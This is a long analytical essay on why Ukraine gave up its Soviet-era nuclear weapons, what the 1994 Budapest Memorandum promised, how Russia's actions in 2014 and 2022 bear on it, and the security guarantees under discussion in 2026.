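Ukraine had less control over the tactical weapons. Kravchuk halted their withdrawal in February 1992, saying he had no proof Russia was destroying them. He was also angry about Russian claims to Crimea and to the Soviet fleet based there. Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they were. In April Kravchuk and Yeltsin agreed that Ukrainians could observe the dismantling, and the last tactical weapons left in May. Sinovets notes that Ukraine's defence ministry, then still under strong Russian influence, was able to resume the transfers without the civilian leaders' consent.

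Sinovets also doubts Budjeryn's statement that all these weapons had coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. The Russian general responsible for nuclear weapons later wrote that Russia did not finish installing the locks until 1993, which would help explain why Moscow was in such a hurry. Budjeryn leaves the question open, but thinks that unlocked weapons would not have changed Ukraine's decision, because Ukraine would still have had to maintain and eventually replace them.

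### What an independent force would have needed

Ukraine could have gained launch control of the strategic missiles within 6 to 18 months, according to estimates from 1993. Sinovets and Budjeryn take these estimates seriously because Ukrainian firms had built guidance systems for other Soviet missiles and some of the hardware that blocked unauthorised launches. They also cite Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, who thought the initial cost of putting together some sort of deterrent would be fairly small.

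The missiles were badly suited to deterring Russia. The SS-24 was designed to reach the United States and, with a minimum range of about 2,700 km, could not hit European Russia. The SS-19 could have hit Moscow, but Ukraine did not make it, its fuel was highly toxic, and its service life was due to end in 1998. Budjeryn thinks the bombers' cruise missiles would have been a better fit, according to *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament* (Shaw 2023), a review of her book. Nobody in Kyiv lobbied to keep them, whereas the SS-24 had the support of the factory that built it. Ukraine could not easily have built a more suitable missile either, because the INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with the most useful ranges, according to NTI's summary of a seminar Budjeryn gave.

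The warheads needed regular servicing that only Russia could provide. *Tangled Webs* (Venable, 2023) reports that the SS-24 missiles did too, and that Russia had stopped maintaining the weapons in Ukraine by 1992. Ukraine could bargain because Pivdenmash serviced the SS-18s in Russia, and the chief designer of its missiles suggested exchanging that service for Russia's. This might have worked for a while, but Ukraine's deterrent would have depended on help from Russia, the country it was meant to deter.

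To keep a lasting nuclear force, Ukraine would have needed new factories. In 1993 its space agency found that the country could build a control and guidance system for the SS-24s, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory for about $3 billion in total. The foreign ministry expected the existing warheads to wear out in five to ten years, after which reprocessing their material would cost $400–500 million a year. Ukraine would therefore have had to start making its own warheads by about 2003 at the latest. It would also have needed satellites for targeting and early warning, and somewhere to test its missiles.

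Ukraine was very short of money. Its economy was shrinking and inflation was out of control. The reactors that supplied about 30 per cent of its energy also ran on Russian fuel.

Specialists draw different conclusions from these facts. Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that Ukraine was technically better placed than India, Pakistan or North Korea, all of which built the bomb despite poverty and foreign disapproval. Pifer stresses that Ukraine lacked the infrastructure to sustain a deterrent, and would have needed either heavy investment or Russian co-operation, which was very unlikely. Robin Möser, the third reviewer in the forum, writes that what Ukraine inherited allowed it, in principle, to enrich uranium and produce plutonium. Budjeryn corrects him, saying Ukraine never got beyond a feasibility study for an enrichment plant.

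Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a deterrent. The figure of 6 to 18 months is for gaining launch control of missiles that would soon be obsolete. The forum gives no date for a complete force that Ukraine could maintain without Russia, and any such date would depend on how much Ukraine was willing to spend and how other countries reacted.

### From a pledge to a bargain

The Rada, Ukraine's parliament, approved the 1990 declaration of sovereignty almost unanimously and hardly discussed its nuclear clause. The explosion at the Chernobyl power station four years earlier had turned many people against everything nuclear. There was also a strategic reason. Volodymyr Vasylenko, one of the drafters, explained that a nuclear force in Ukraine would inevitably be tied to Russia's, so "by being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence".

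The politicians who had pressed for the pledge began to qualify it as soon as Ukraine became independent. In September 1991 Vyacheslav Chornovil, a leader of the independence movement Rukh, declared that Ukraine, like Russia, was a rightful heir to Soviet weapons. He still wanted to eliminate them, but gradually and by treaty. The quarrel over Crimea hardened opinion the following spring, and on 9 April 1992 the Rada for the first time demanded security guarantees as a condition of disarming.

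START I gave Ukraine its first real leverage. Washington wanted to keep the treaty between itself and Moscow, but it could not carry out inspections in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan without their consent. So the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 made all three countries parties to the treaty, alongside Russia, in exchange for their promise to join the NPT. The Americans also insisted that the three presidents promise in letters to eliminate all the nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years, so that no one could later claim to have promised only reductions.

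The protocol did not settle who owned the weapons in the meantime. Russia attached a statement that the three countries were already non-nuclear. Ukraine attached a note claiming that it had the right to possess nuclear weapons and was voluntarily giving up that right.

Ukrainian politicians meant different things by ownership. For Kravchuk it was mainly a claim to compensation. Yuri Kostenko, the minister who led the parliamentary group studying the treaties, wanted to keep the 46 SS-24s until Ukraine found other ways to protect itself. Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired missile general who also sat in the Rada, was one of very few people to argue openly for a deterrent. Even he proposed operating it jointly with Russia, and he seemed more worried about the United States than about Russia. The foreign ministry replied that Moscow would agree only in return for a close political and military union,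 which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid.

Talks with Russia collapsed in September 1993 over which warheads Ukraine would give up. The Russian draft said that "all" warheads would leave Ukraine within two years. The Ukrainians wanted the text to cover only warheads under START, which they took to exclude those on the SS-24 missiles.

On 18 November the Rada ratified START I but rejected the commitment to join the NPT. It agreed to give up only 36 per cent of the missiles and 42 per cent of the warheads, which would have left about 113 missiles in place. It offered to drop these reservations in return for security guarantees and compensation. Washington and Moscow refused to recognise the ratification as valid.

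Pifer, who took part in the negotiations, still wonders whether Kravchuk's government and the Rada had agreed to play good cop and bad cop. In 2019 he asked a former senior Ukrainian official, who "deftly avoided" answering. Whether or not it was planned, the vote led American diplomats to step up their efforts, and the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. The table gives Pifer's summary of the statement's main terms.

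| Issue | What the three countries agreed |
|---|---|
| Warheads | Ukraine sends them to Russia for dismantling |
| Value of the uranium | Russia supplies Ukraine with reactor fuel in compensation |
| Cost of dismantling | The United States helps pay to eliminate the missiles, silos and bombers |
| Security | Ukraine receives assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain once it joins the NPT |

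Russia could compensate Ukraine with fuel because highly enriched uranium from warheads can be diluted for use in power stations. Russia would keep the uranium and send Ukraine fuel assemblies containing an equivalent amount, less the cost of converting it. A secret annex extended this to the tactical weapons that had already left Ukraine, and American money covered the cost. This was a gain for Ukraine because Yeltsin had refused to pay for those weapons in 1993.

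The exchange began with a small instalment. Under the annex that Pifer reprints, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads in the first ten months and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Jervis recommends dividing bargains into steps like this, so that either side can stop if the other fails to deliver. The security assurances could not be divided this way, because they would matter most after the last warhead had gone.

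The Rada dropped its conditions on START I but still put off joining the NPT. Leonid Kuchma, a former director of Pivdenmash, won the presidency in July 1994. He told President Clinton that Ukraine had already sent 307 warheads to Russia. Less than two weeks later he visited the missile base at Pervomaisk and said he meant to keep the SS-24s and fit them with conventional warheads. It is unclear whether he was hedging, bargaining or trying to save his old factory. When an American envoy arrived in September to argue for the NPT, Ukraine's leaders had already decided to join.

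Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, voted to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 16 November 1994. Under the law it passed, Ukraine still owned the weapons, and would regard the use of force by a nuclear state against its territory as a threat to its "supreme interests" and therefore grounds for leaving the treaty. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in the spring of 1996. It also gave Russia some of the missiles and bombers in return for debt relief.

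### How well the explanations hold up

Chernobyl explains the 1990 pledge better than the 1994 decision. Budjeryn finds that worries about Russia and independence soon overshadowed the accident in Ukrainian debates. It still had influence, though. In late 1992, Kravchuk told a Dutch interviewer that even a conventional missile could cause a catastrophe by hitting a nuclear power station. He concluded that all nuclear weapons should be destroyed, though a nuclear strategist might have seen the same danger as a useful threat.

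Sinovets and Budjeryn take this as a sign that Ukraine's leaders were not used to thinking in terms of deterrence. They find very few references to deterrence in the records, and the head of the general staff told them nobody had ever asked him for plans to take operational control. But the idea was available in Ukraine. When an organisation gave members of the Rada two American essays, one by John Mearsheimer for a Ukrainian deterrent and one by Steven Miller against it, the members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

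Kravchuk's intentions are also uncertain. He told Budjeryn in 2017 that Ukraine had never seriously considered independent control. But in the forum, Sinovets cites her 2016 interview with him as evidence that in early 1992 he was apparently interested in creating a deterrent. Both interviews took place more than twenty years after the events. The defence ministry's documents might show which version is closer to the truth, but Budjeryn could not get access to them.

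Economic need gave Ukraine a strong reason to give up the weapons. It needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had great influence, and The Strategy Bridge notes that Washington made its own aid conditional on quick and complete disarmament. Poverty alone can't explain the outcome, since poorer countries have built nuclear weapons. But Ukraine's government wanted to join the Western economy, so isolation would have hurt it more than it hurt North Korea.

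American and Russian pressure mattered, though some of it backfired. Western delegations to Kyiv asked about the warheads first, and Ukrainian politicians concluded that the weapons must be valuable. An American adviser to the Rada said Ukrainians believed that as long as they had nuclear weapons, the United States would step in if Russia invaded. Shaw quotes Borys Tarasyuk, Ukraine's chief negotiator, as saying that with a different American policy Ukraine would have ratified START I "long ago". The talks moved faster after the Clinton administration offered a broader relationship in mid-1993 and joined the negotiations that autumn. Ukraine's terms improved after it said no, which suggests that it did not simply give in to threats.

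Ukraine's fear of Russia seems to have slowed disarmament, but its wish for independence also gave it reasons to disarm. Möser cites Budjeryn's finding that each country's willingness to disarm depended on its relations with Moscow. Ukraine had the worst relations and bargained hardest. However, the missile forces kept thousands of troops in Ukraine under a chain of command that led to Moscow, and removing the weapons would cut that link. Venable quotes a retired general who called disarmament "the price of our independence", and Western governments had made diplomatic recognition conditional on a pledge to disarm.

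Sinovets adds an industrial reason. In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Pivdenmash, a Ukrainian factory, specialised in these missiles, and Russia now wanted to stop depending on a foreign supplier for them. Pivdenmash therefore stood to lose its main customer, which weakened the case for keeping the missiles to protect the industry.

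### How much the NPT mattered

Budjeryn's most distinctive argument is about the NPT, which recognizes only nuclear and non-nuclear states. Ukraine wanted to be something in between, a state that owned nuclear weapons but was giving them up. Kazakhstan had tried something similar in early 1992, arguing that the Soviet Union had tested bombs on its soil since 1949, well before the treaty's cut-off date. The American secretary of state told Kazakhstan's president that there was no "third way". Under the treaty's rules, Ukraine's claim to have inherited its weapons looked like an attempt to become a new nuclear power, and Ukraine could not press that claim without being treated like North Korea.

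An obvious objection is that the two strongest countries involved wanted the weapons in Russia anyway and only used the NPT to justify it. Budjeryn (2026), in *Structure amid change*, notes that Russia also took over the Soviet Union's standing under the treaty and its permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Because the treaty's rules and these countries' interests favored the same outcome, it is hard to separate their effects.

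One piece of evidence for Budjeryn's view is that US officials disagreed at first. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, initially welcomed the spread of Soviet weapons among several countries, because it would break up the old arsenal and strengthen the new states against Moscow. The State Department's concern for the NPT prevailed, so the treaty helped determine what the United States wanted.

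The second is a confidential memorandum from February 1993, in which Ukraine's foreign ministry warned the country's leaders that keeping the weapons would make Ukraine a violator of the non-proliferation regime and set a dangerous precedent for others. The diplomats used the treaty's categories among themselves as well as with foreigners. They were probably also worried about sanctions, but the treaty largely determined what would count as an offence.

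The NPT seems to have ruled out the middle course that many Ukrainians preferred. Money, the hope of Western partnership and the difficulty of maintaining the arsenal did more than the treaty to make them choose disarmament over defiance.

### How voluntary was it?

Ukraine could have refused, at least for some years. Its soldiers guarded the warheads, and the Rada showed in November 1993 that it would vote against two superpowers. According to NTI, Budjeryn concludes that Ukraine gave up at most "a nuclear option" rather than a full deterrent. Ukraine chose to give up that option, but its alternatives were expensive and its bargaining position was weakening as the missiles aged.

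Ukraine's 1990 pledge was unilateral restraint, since nobody had promised anything in return. By 1994 Ukraine was trading the warheads for fuel, money and promises. The trade was not reciprocal restraint, because Russia received the warheads for dismantling but kept thousands of its own.

People who were involved disagree about whether Ukraine got a fair deal. Pifer, in Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, calls the Trilateral Statement a win for all three countries, because Ukraine got the assurances, compensation and assistance it had asked for and avoided becoming an outcast. Kostenko has argued that it could have got more. He may be right about money, since holding out had already produced the payment for the tactical weapons. There is less reason to think Ukraine could have got more on security, because it had asked for guarantees since April 1992, and by the end of that year it was clear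 that Washington would go little further than the assurances it gave every non-nuclear member of the NPT.

The decision also depended on what Ukraine's leaders expected from Russia. A member of the democratic opposition told *The Guardian* in September 1991 that "we are afraid of Russia", and many of his colleagues agreed. But they mostly feared pressure over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and energy. Budjeryn found no widespread worry in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war, and Pifer thinks Ukraine might well have decided differently if its leaders had seriously expected one.

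## What did the Budapest Memorandum promise, and how was it broken?

The memorandum Ukraine signed in Budapest has a short preamble and six numbered paragraphs. The Trilateral Statement of January 1994 had already contained nearly the same text, as CISAC notes, so Ukraine had eleven months to consider what it would receive.

### The six paragraphs

Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom made almost all the promises. Ukraine's commitment to eliminate the weapons on its territory appears only in the preamble. The table paraphrases the text the United Nations published and adds the origin of each promise, as given in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28* (Soldatenko, 2023).

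| Paragraph | What the three powers promised | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, and never to use any of their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter | UN Charter, 1945 |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to bend Ukraine's sovereign decisions to their own interests | Helsinki Final Act |
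| 4 | To seek immediate UN Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffers, or is threatened with, aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Earlier assurances to all NPT members without nuclear weapons |
| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state | The same earlier assurances |
| 6 | To consult, together with Ukraine, if a question arises about these commitments | New |

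In each of the memorandum's first five paragraphs, the three governments "reaffirm" something they had already promised elsewhere, such as in the Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement among 35 European and North American states. So the memorandum mostly repeated existing promises, this time naming Ukraine specifically.

Soldatenko, a Ukrainian lawyer, finds two real additions in the memorandum. One is the phrase "existing borders", which Ukraine had asked for. The agreement that dissolved the Soviet Union in December 1991 had recognised the new states' borders only within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose grouping that Russia dominated. Russia wanted to repeat that qualification in 1994, but Ukraine refused. The borders mattered to Ukraine because in 1993 the Russian parliament had declared that the Crimean port of Sevastopol belonged to Russia.

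The other addition is the duty to consult in paragraph 6. It gave Ukraine a way to involve the United States and Britain in its disputes with Russia that a newly independent country could not take for granted.

Paragraph 4, which looks like the strongest promise of help, is much narrower than many summaries suggest. Grammatically, "in which nuclear weapons are used" could apply only to the threat of aggression, so that any actual attack on Ukraine would count. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Russia Without Law* (2022) considers this reading and rejects it, because both American and Russian officials have since described the promise as covering only nuclear aggression. The wider reading would not have helped much anyway, since Russia can veto any Security Council response to a Russian attack.

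If Russia invaded with tanks, then, all the memorandum required the United States and the United Kingdom to do was hold a meeting.

### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. It defines no event after which someone must act and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. It also gives no one the job of inspecting compliance or deciding whether a breach has occurred.

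Ukraine's disarmament was far easier to check than the promises it received in return. American inspectors could visit Ukraine's missile bases under START I, and Russia could count the warheads as they arrived. Inspectors would probably have added little to checking Russia's promises, because everyone could see Russia take Crimea. A more serious problem was that the parties had not agreed on any consequence for breaking those promises.

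Some of the omissions helped Ukraine. Soldatenko points out that the memorandum could have required Ukraine to stay neutral between Russia and NATO, or limited the help other countries could give it after a breach. It did neither, so neither Ukraine's effort to join NATO nor its supporters' weapons shipments violated the memorandum.

### "Assurances" and "guarantees"

The memorandum's English title uses "assurances" while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use "guarantees", and people still argue about the difference. Neither word appears in the six paragraphs in any of the three languages, so changing the title would not have created a duty to fight.

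American diplomats noticed the problem at the time. Steven Pifer told Newsweek that he met his Russian and Ukrainian counterparts in early 1994 with instructions to have both delegations state for the record that they understood the word in its English sense (Averre, 2026, *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*).

Soldatenko disputes the common explanation that the mismatch arose because Russian and Ukrainian do not distinguish between the two ideas. Both languages have closer equivalents of "assurances" (*zavereniya* in Russian, *zapevnennya* in Ukrainian). He thinks the parties probably chose different words on purpose, and that the Rada would not have accepted the weaker one. If he is right, Ukraine's diplomats knew what the word meant to the Americans, while its legislators could read it as a stronger commitment.

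In the memorandum's English text, the three powers reaffirm an "obligation" only in paragraph 2, where the UN Charter already bound them in law, and a "commitment" in the other four. The Russian and Ukrainian versions use the ordinary word for "obligation" in all five. This fits Pifer's recollection that State Department lawyers wanted the English wording to create only political commitments.

Stronger wording might not have helped Ukraine much. Soldatenko mentions that President Nixon gave South Vietnam "absolute assurances" of swift and severe retaliation if the North broke their peace agreement. North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975, after Nixon had left office, and the United States did not retaliate.

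### Does it bind in law?

Lawyers disagree about whether the memorandum is a treaty or a political deal. Soldatenko argues that the signatories deliberately left this open because the Rada insisted on a legally binding document and the three powers did not want to give one.

Several facts support Ukraine's view that the memorandum is binding. In the Ukrainian version, it "enters into force" on signature, a phrase the International Court of Justice has treated in another case as a sign of a binding agreement. When the Rada approved the NPT, it made its approval conditional on security guarantees in an "international legal document". Its members had chosen that phrase to replace "memorandum", which one of them took to mean "we sat, chatted, and that's it". Ukraine also had the United Nations register the memorandum as a treaty on 2 October 2014, and neither the United States nor Britain objected.

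Other evidence suggests that the memorandum is not legally binding. The English and Russian versions use a softer phrase, saying that the memorandum "will become applicable". The UN secretariat holds that registering a document does not make it a treaty. Völkerrechtsblog reports that when Ukraine proposed a largely similar draft in 1992, the American ambassador told its foreign ministry that the United States would not give binding guarantees, and British officials said much the same. Even the Rada referred to "political obligations" in 2010, when it was asking for better guarantees.

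Whether the memorandum is legally binding depends partly on whether a court gives more weight to what the negotiators meant or to what they wrote and did. American recollections matter much more under the first approach. The US government has not always been clear about its own position. Wikipedia's *Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances* quotes an American statement that the memorandum "is not legally binding", but Soldatenko describes a later secretary of state, Antony Blinken, avoiding a direct question about legal obligations.

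Whether the memorandum is a treaty matters less than the debate about it suggests. Russia's use of force was illegal under the UN Charter either way. If the memorandum is a treaty, Russia also broke legal duties to respect Ukraine's borders, avoid economic coercion and consult. But the United States and the United Kingdom would still have no legal duty to fight, because the memorandum does not promise that they will.

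If the memorandum was merely political, the Rada never received the legal document it had made a condition of joining the NPT. Soldatenko thinks this may have made Ukraine's consent to the treaty defective. Governments that want Ukraine to stay in the treaty have little reason to press that point.

### What each side expected

Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Averre that the memorandum "was not doomed to fail" and that he would not have signed it otherwise. He said that Ukraine had to trust the international order, that he saw the Western powers as models of credibility, and that he did not doubt that Boris Yeltsin was friendly. He could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin.

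Pifer gave a similar account. When the Ukrainians asked what the United States would do if Russia broke its word, the Americans answered that they would not send the 82nd Airborne, an elite army division, but that "we will do things". Nobody discussed what those things would be, because the Americans too were thinking of Yeltsin, who accepted Ukraine's right to exist within its 1991 borders.

Both men are recalling events from more than thirty years ago, and both have reason to present the deal as sensible at the time. Their accounts also leave out some of the distrust. Ukraine would hardly have fought to remove a qualification about its borders if Yeltsin's friendliness had seemed enough. Its leaders probably thought that American interest would keep Russian pressure manageable. Relying on Yeltsin raised the commitment problem again, because he could not bind his successor.

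The American spoken promise is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that it did not specify what the United States would do. A government could claim to have kept such a promise by running a large arms programme or by only sending a stern letter. Brookings' *One more time on avoiding a new Cold War* rejects the idea that the United States owes Ukraine nothing, because that was not what American officials told the Ukrainians in 1994. Soldatenko goes further and argues that Washington and London must help Ukraine, partly because of these conversations.

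Averre's third interview was with Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian lieutenant general who worked on treaties at the defence ministry. He spoke mainly about what Russia wants now. He complained that everybody talks about Ukraine's security while Russia worries about its own, and said Russia does not want NATO to encircle it or to have offensive forces on its borders. Russia could have asked for a promise of Ukrainian neutrality in 1994, but the memorandum contains no such promise.

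### Before Crimea

The consultation clause seems to have worked at least once. In 2003 Russia began building a causeway towards Tuzla, a small Ukrainian island between Crimea and the Russian mainland. Oleksandr Chalyi, a former senior Ukrainian diplomat whom Soldatenko cites, said that Ukraine invoked the clause and that informal talks with Russian and American diplomats were instrumental in ending the crisis. Ukraine had also sent border guards to the island, so the talks may not have been the only reason the crisis ended.

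Russia still accepted the memorandum in 2009, when it joined the United States in declaring that the assurances "will remain in effect", as Cohen recalls in the Kyiv Post.

Economic pressure is the hardest breach to prove. Russia cut off Ukraine's gas in 2006 and 2009 during disputes over prices and debts. In August 2013, while Ukraine was preparing to sign an association agreement with the European Union, Russian customs officers held up Ukrainian goods at the border. President Viktor Yanukovych postponed the signing in November, and in December Russia offered to buy $15 billion of Ukrainian bonds and to sell Ukraine gas at a discount.

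Paragraph 3 covers only coercion "designed" to control Ukraine's sovereign choices, so whether Russia breached it depends on Russia's motive. In the Kremlin's *Vladimir Putin answered journalists' questions on the situation in Ukraine* (2014), Putin defended ending the gas discount as purely commercial, saying that Ukraine already owed about $1.5 billion and was not paying its current bills. A supplier can reasonably stop discounting gas for a customer who does not pay. The customs checks of 2013 are much harder to explain commercially, because they came just as Ukraine was making a choice that Russia opposed.

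### Crimea and the meeting in Paris

Yanukovych fled Kyiv on 21 February 2014 after months of protests and the shooting of dozens of demonstrators, and Ukraine's parliament voted to remove him. Within a week, soldiers without insignia were seizing government buildings and surrounding Ukrainian bases in Crimea. On 4 March, Putin told journalists that the soldiers were "local self-defence units", that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop, and that Russia was not considering making Crimea part of its territory. Russia annexed it two weeks later. In April, Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had backed the self-defence forces.

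Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum. On 5 March the American secretary of state, John Kerry, met the British and Ukrainian foreign ministers in Paris. In the *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (UK government, 2014), the three regretted that Russia had declined an invitation. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in Paris that day for other meetings, and Kerry said he hoped they would all meet that afternoon (*Remarks With British Foreign Secretary William Hague*, 2014).

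An unnamed Russian Foreign Ministry official gave a different account in Interfax's *Russian Foreign Ministry source responds to reports Ukraine talks rejected* (2014), saying that Ukraine had never asked for a meeting of foreign ministers in Paris. The official said Lavrov was already meeting Western ministers when the Americans asked whether the Ukrainian minister, who "happened to be in the same building one floor above", could join them. The official called this a stunt.

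Russia knew that Ukraine wanted to consult, even if nobody had properly arranged that particular encounter. The UK government's *UK's response to the situation in Ukraine* records that EU foreign ministers had called on Russia days earlier to agree without delay to Ukraine's request for talks, including under the memorandum. If Russia had objected only to the format, it could have proposed another one. Instead, it refused consultations again that September, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow refuses to discuss Budapest Memorandum* (2014), by which time fighting had spread to eastern Ukraine.

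The United States and the United Kingdom consulted, as paragraph 6 required. At the Paris meeting they called for international observers and direct talks between Ukraine and Russia, and warned Russia of political and economic consequences. They also praised the new Ukrainian government for avoiding steps that might escalate the crisis. Paragraph 6 does not require the parties to reach a decision, and it has no provision for a party that stays away, so Russia could make it ineffective by not attending.

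### The 2022 appeal and the invasion

On 19 February 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene consultations under the memorandum, and that he was now trying a fourth time. If the consultations did not take place or produced no security guarantees, he said, Ukraine would be entitled to doubt everything agreed in 1994. Soldatenko takes this as a hint that Ukraine might leave the NPT, a step for which the Rada had established a basis when it approved the treaty.

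No consultation took place before Russia invaded five days later. The next day the United States put a resolution to the Security Council demanding that Russia stop, and Russia vetoed it. Russia broke paragraphs 1 and 2 on a far larger scale than in 2014, and in September 2022 it declared four more Ukrainian regions to be Russian territory.

An April 2022 article on Völkerrechtsblog found that Russia had not violated the nuclear paragraphs, because its officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons only in general terms and only in extreme self-defence, as other nuclear powers do. That judgement is questionable, since a threat meant to deter others from helping a victim of invasion is hardly defensive. But Russia had not used nuclear weapons against Ukraine by December 2026, so it had kept at least the core of paragraph 5.

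### Russia's defences

Russian officials have defended their country's conduct in several ways, some of which contradict each other.

Putin argued on 4 March 2014 that if Ukraine had had a revolution, then a new state was emerging there, and Russia had "signed no binding agreements" with it. But a state normally keeps its rights and obligations under its agreements when its government changes, even violently. Putin also undermined his argument in the same press conference by calling Yanukovych the only legitimate president of Ukraine, which assumes that the old state still existed. His foreign ministry abandoned the argument within a month, when it said that Russia "strictly observed and still observes" its obligations to respect Ukraine's sovereignty.

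That claim comes from *Statement by the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs regarding accusations* (2014), which also contains Russia's most developed defence. The ministry argued that Russia had never undertaken to force part of Ukraine to stay in the country against its residents' will. It said that 97 per cent of voters in Crimea had chosen to join Russia, and that Ukraine had lost the territory through internal processes unrelated to the memorandum.

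This argument has some merit, because the memorandum does not oblige Russia to hold Ukraine together. If Crimea had broken away without outside help, Russia would not have used force. But the vote took place while Russian soldiers controlled the peninsula, and the OSCE, Europe's main election-monitoring body, did not observe it. Even if the vote had been fair, Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders, and annexing territory inside them is very hard to reconcile with that promise.

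In January 2016, Lavrov said that the memorandum "contains only one obligation", not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and that Russia had kept it. Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* (2016) calls this "patently and absurdly false", and the memorandum's first three paragraphs contradict it. In paragraph 2, for example, the three powers promised never to use *any* of their weapons against Ukraine, apart from the stated exceptions. Lavrov's ministry had itself referred in 2014 to "all the other obligations under the Budapest Memorandum".

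The ministry's version of the nuclear argument was more careful. It said that only the nuclear pledge concerned non-proliferation and that the others merely copied OSCE principles, so Russia had not damaged the NPT. The other pledges did come from those principles, but the memorandum's full title ties every pledge to Ukraine's joining the NPT. A government deciding whether to give up nuclear weapons will also want to know whether it would be invaded, not only whether it would face a nuclear attack.

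Moscow has also accused the West of breaking the memorandum first. In March 2014, China Daily (2014) reported, the Russian foreign ministry said that American and European threats of sanctions against Ukraine's leaders during the protests amounted to economic pressure, and that the constant presence of Western envoys among the protesters had encouraged a coup. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum does address economic pressure. However, the threats were a response to violence against protesters, and the European Union never signed the memorandum. Even if Washington had broken paragraph 3, that would not have entitled Russia to take territory from Ukraine, which had not made the threats.

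Lavrov added that the new leaders in Kyiv had themselves violated the memorandum by failing to form a national unity government, according to UNIAN's *Lavrov forgets text of Budapest Memorandum, talks about "coup in Ukraine"*. No paragraph of the memorandum deals with how Ukraine forms its governments.

Other officials have played down the document altogether. StopFake quotes a Russian delegate to an NPT conference who called it "in essence a political declaration" and said that its legal foundation had been undermined long before 2014. That claim is hard to reconcile with Russia's reaffirmation of the memorandum in 2009, and Russia would still have broken a promise even if the promise was only political. In May 2014 Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, answered a question about eastern Ukraine by saying "we do not have to guarantee anything to anybody", as Dolgov (2014) reported in The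 Moscow Times, though the Russian title of the document that Yeltsin signed is "Memorandum on Security Guarantees".

Only the self-defence argument relies on an exception in the memorandum. When Putin announced the invasion in 2022, he cited the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and a request for help from Donetsk and Luhansk, two breakaway regions that Russia had recognised as states three days earlier. But Ukraine had not attacked Russia, and paragraph 1 would offer no protection if a state could create an exception by recognising part of its neighbour as a new country. On 2 March the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5.

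Putin had prepared a related argument in 2014 by saying that Yanukovych had asked him to send troops. He could not easily rely on it while denying that the soldiers in Crimea were Russian. He also conceded that Yanukovych no longer had any power, and even a valid request to protect Ukrainian citizens would not have allowed Russia to take their land.

### What Kyiv wants this time

Since 2022 Ukraine has tried to replace the memorandum with something stronger. Andriy Yermak, then Zelensky's chief of staff, promised "no more Budapest Memorandums", and Ukraine proposed a Kyiv Security Compact with legally binding guarantees. In November 2025 a 28-point draft from the Trump administration offered Ukraine unspecified guarantees but would have kept it out of NATO and limited the size of its army. At the end of December, Zelensky said the United States was offering guarantees for 15 years, and that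 he had asked for as many as 50.

A year later, the United States and Ukraine still disagreed about what the guarantees would contain. Zadorozhnyy (2026), in *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees*, reports that at a meeting in Berlin on 19 November 2026, Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said the president was ready to consider an arrangement modelled on Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty. Under Article 5, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. American negotiators had privately ruled out troops or bases in Ukraine, and Zelensky has told allies that he does not understand what the commitment would mean without them.

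| | Budapest, 1994 | American position, November 2026 | What Kyiv wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Russia attacks | Consultation | An "Article 5-like" response, details unclear | A written account of who would do what |
| Foreign troops in Ukraine | None | No American troops or bases | Yes |
| Duration | No end date | Unclear | Decades, preferably for ever |
| When to write it down | Before the last warheads left | In the final peace deal | Now |

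An "Article 5-like" promise could be rather weak. Article 5 itself lets each ally decide what help to give, including whether to fight. NATO makes up for this with joint plans, shared headquarters and troops stationed in exposed countries, so an attacker would probably have to fight several allies at once. If Ukraine received only similar wording, it would have NATO's vague commitment without the arrangements that make it credible. One American official told Zadorozhnyy and his colleagues that the package might include "support or other measures", which sounds uncomfortably like what Pifer's delegation said in 1994.

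Kuchma has drawn the same lesson. He told Averre that even inside NATO, nobody could be certain Article 5 would work, and that any new arrangement must set out "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances". Asked whether he trusted the Trump administration's commitments, Zelensky said Ukraine needed guarantees that would last much longer than the two years Trump has left in office.

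European governments might provide some of what Washington will not. A group led by France, Germany and the United Kingdom has been considering sending troops after a ceasefire, and France, Italy and the United Kingdom are among those that support Ukraine joining NATO. But Russia rejects both ideas. It also demands that Ukraine give up four eastern regions, including the parts Ukraine still holds, and that NATO reduce its forces in Eastern Europe to their 1997 level.

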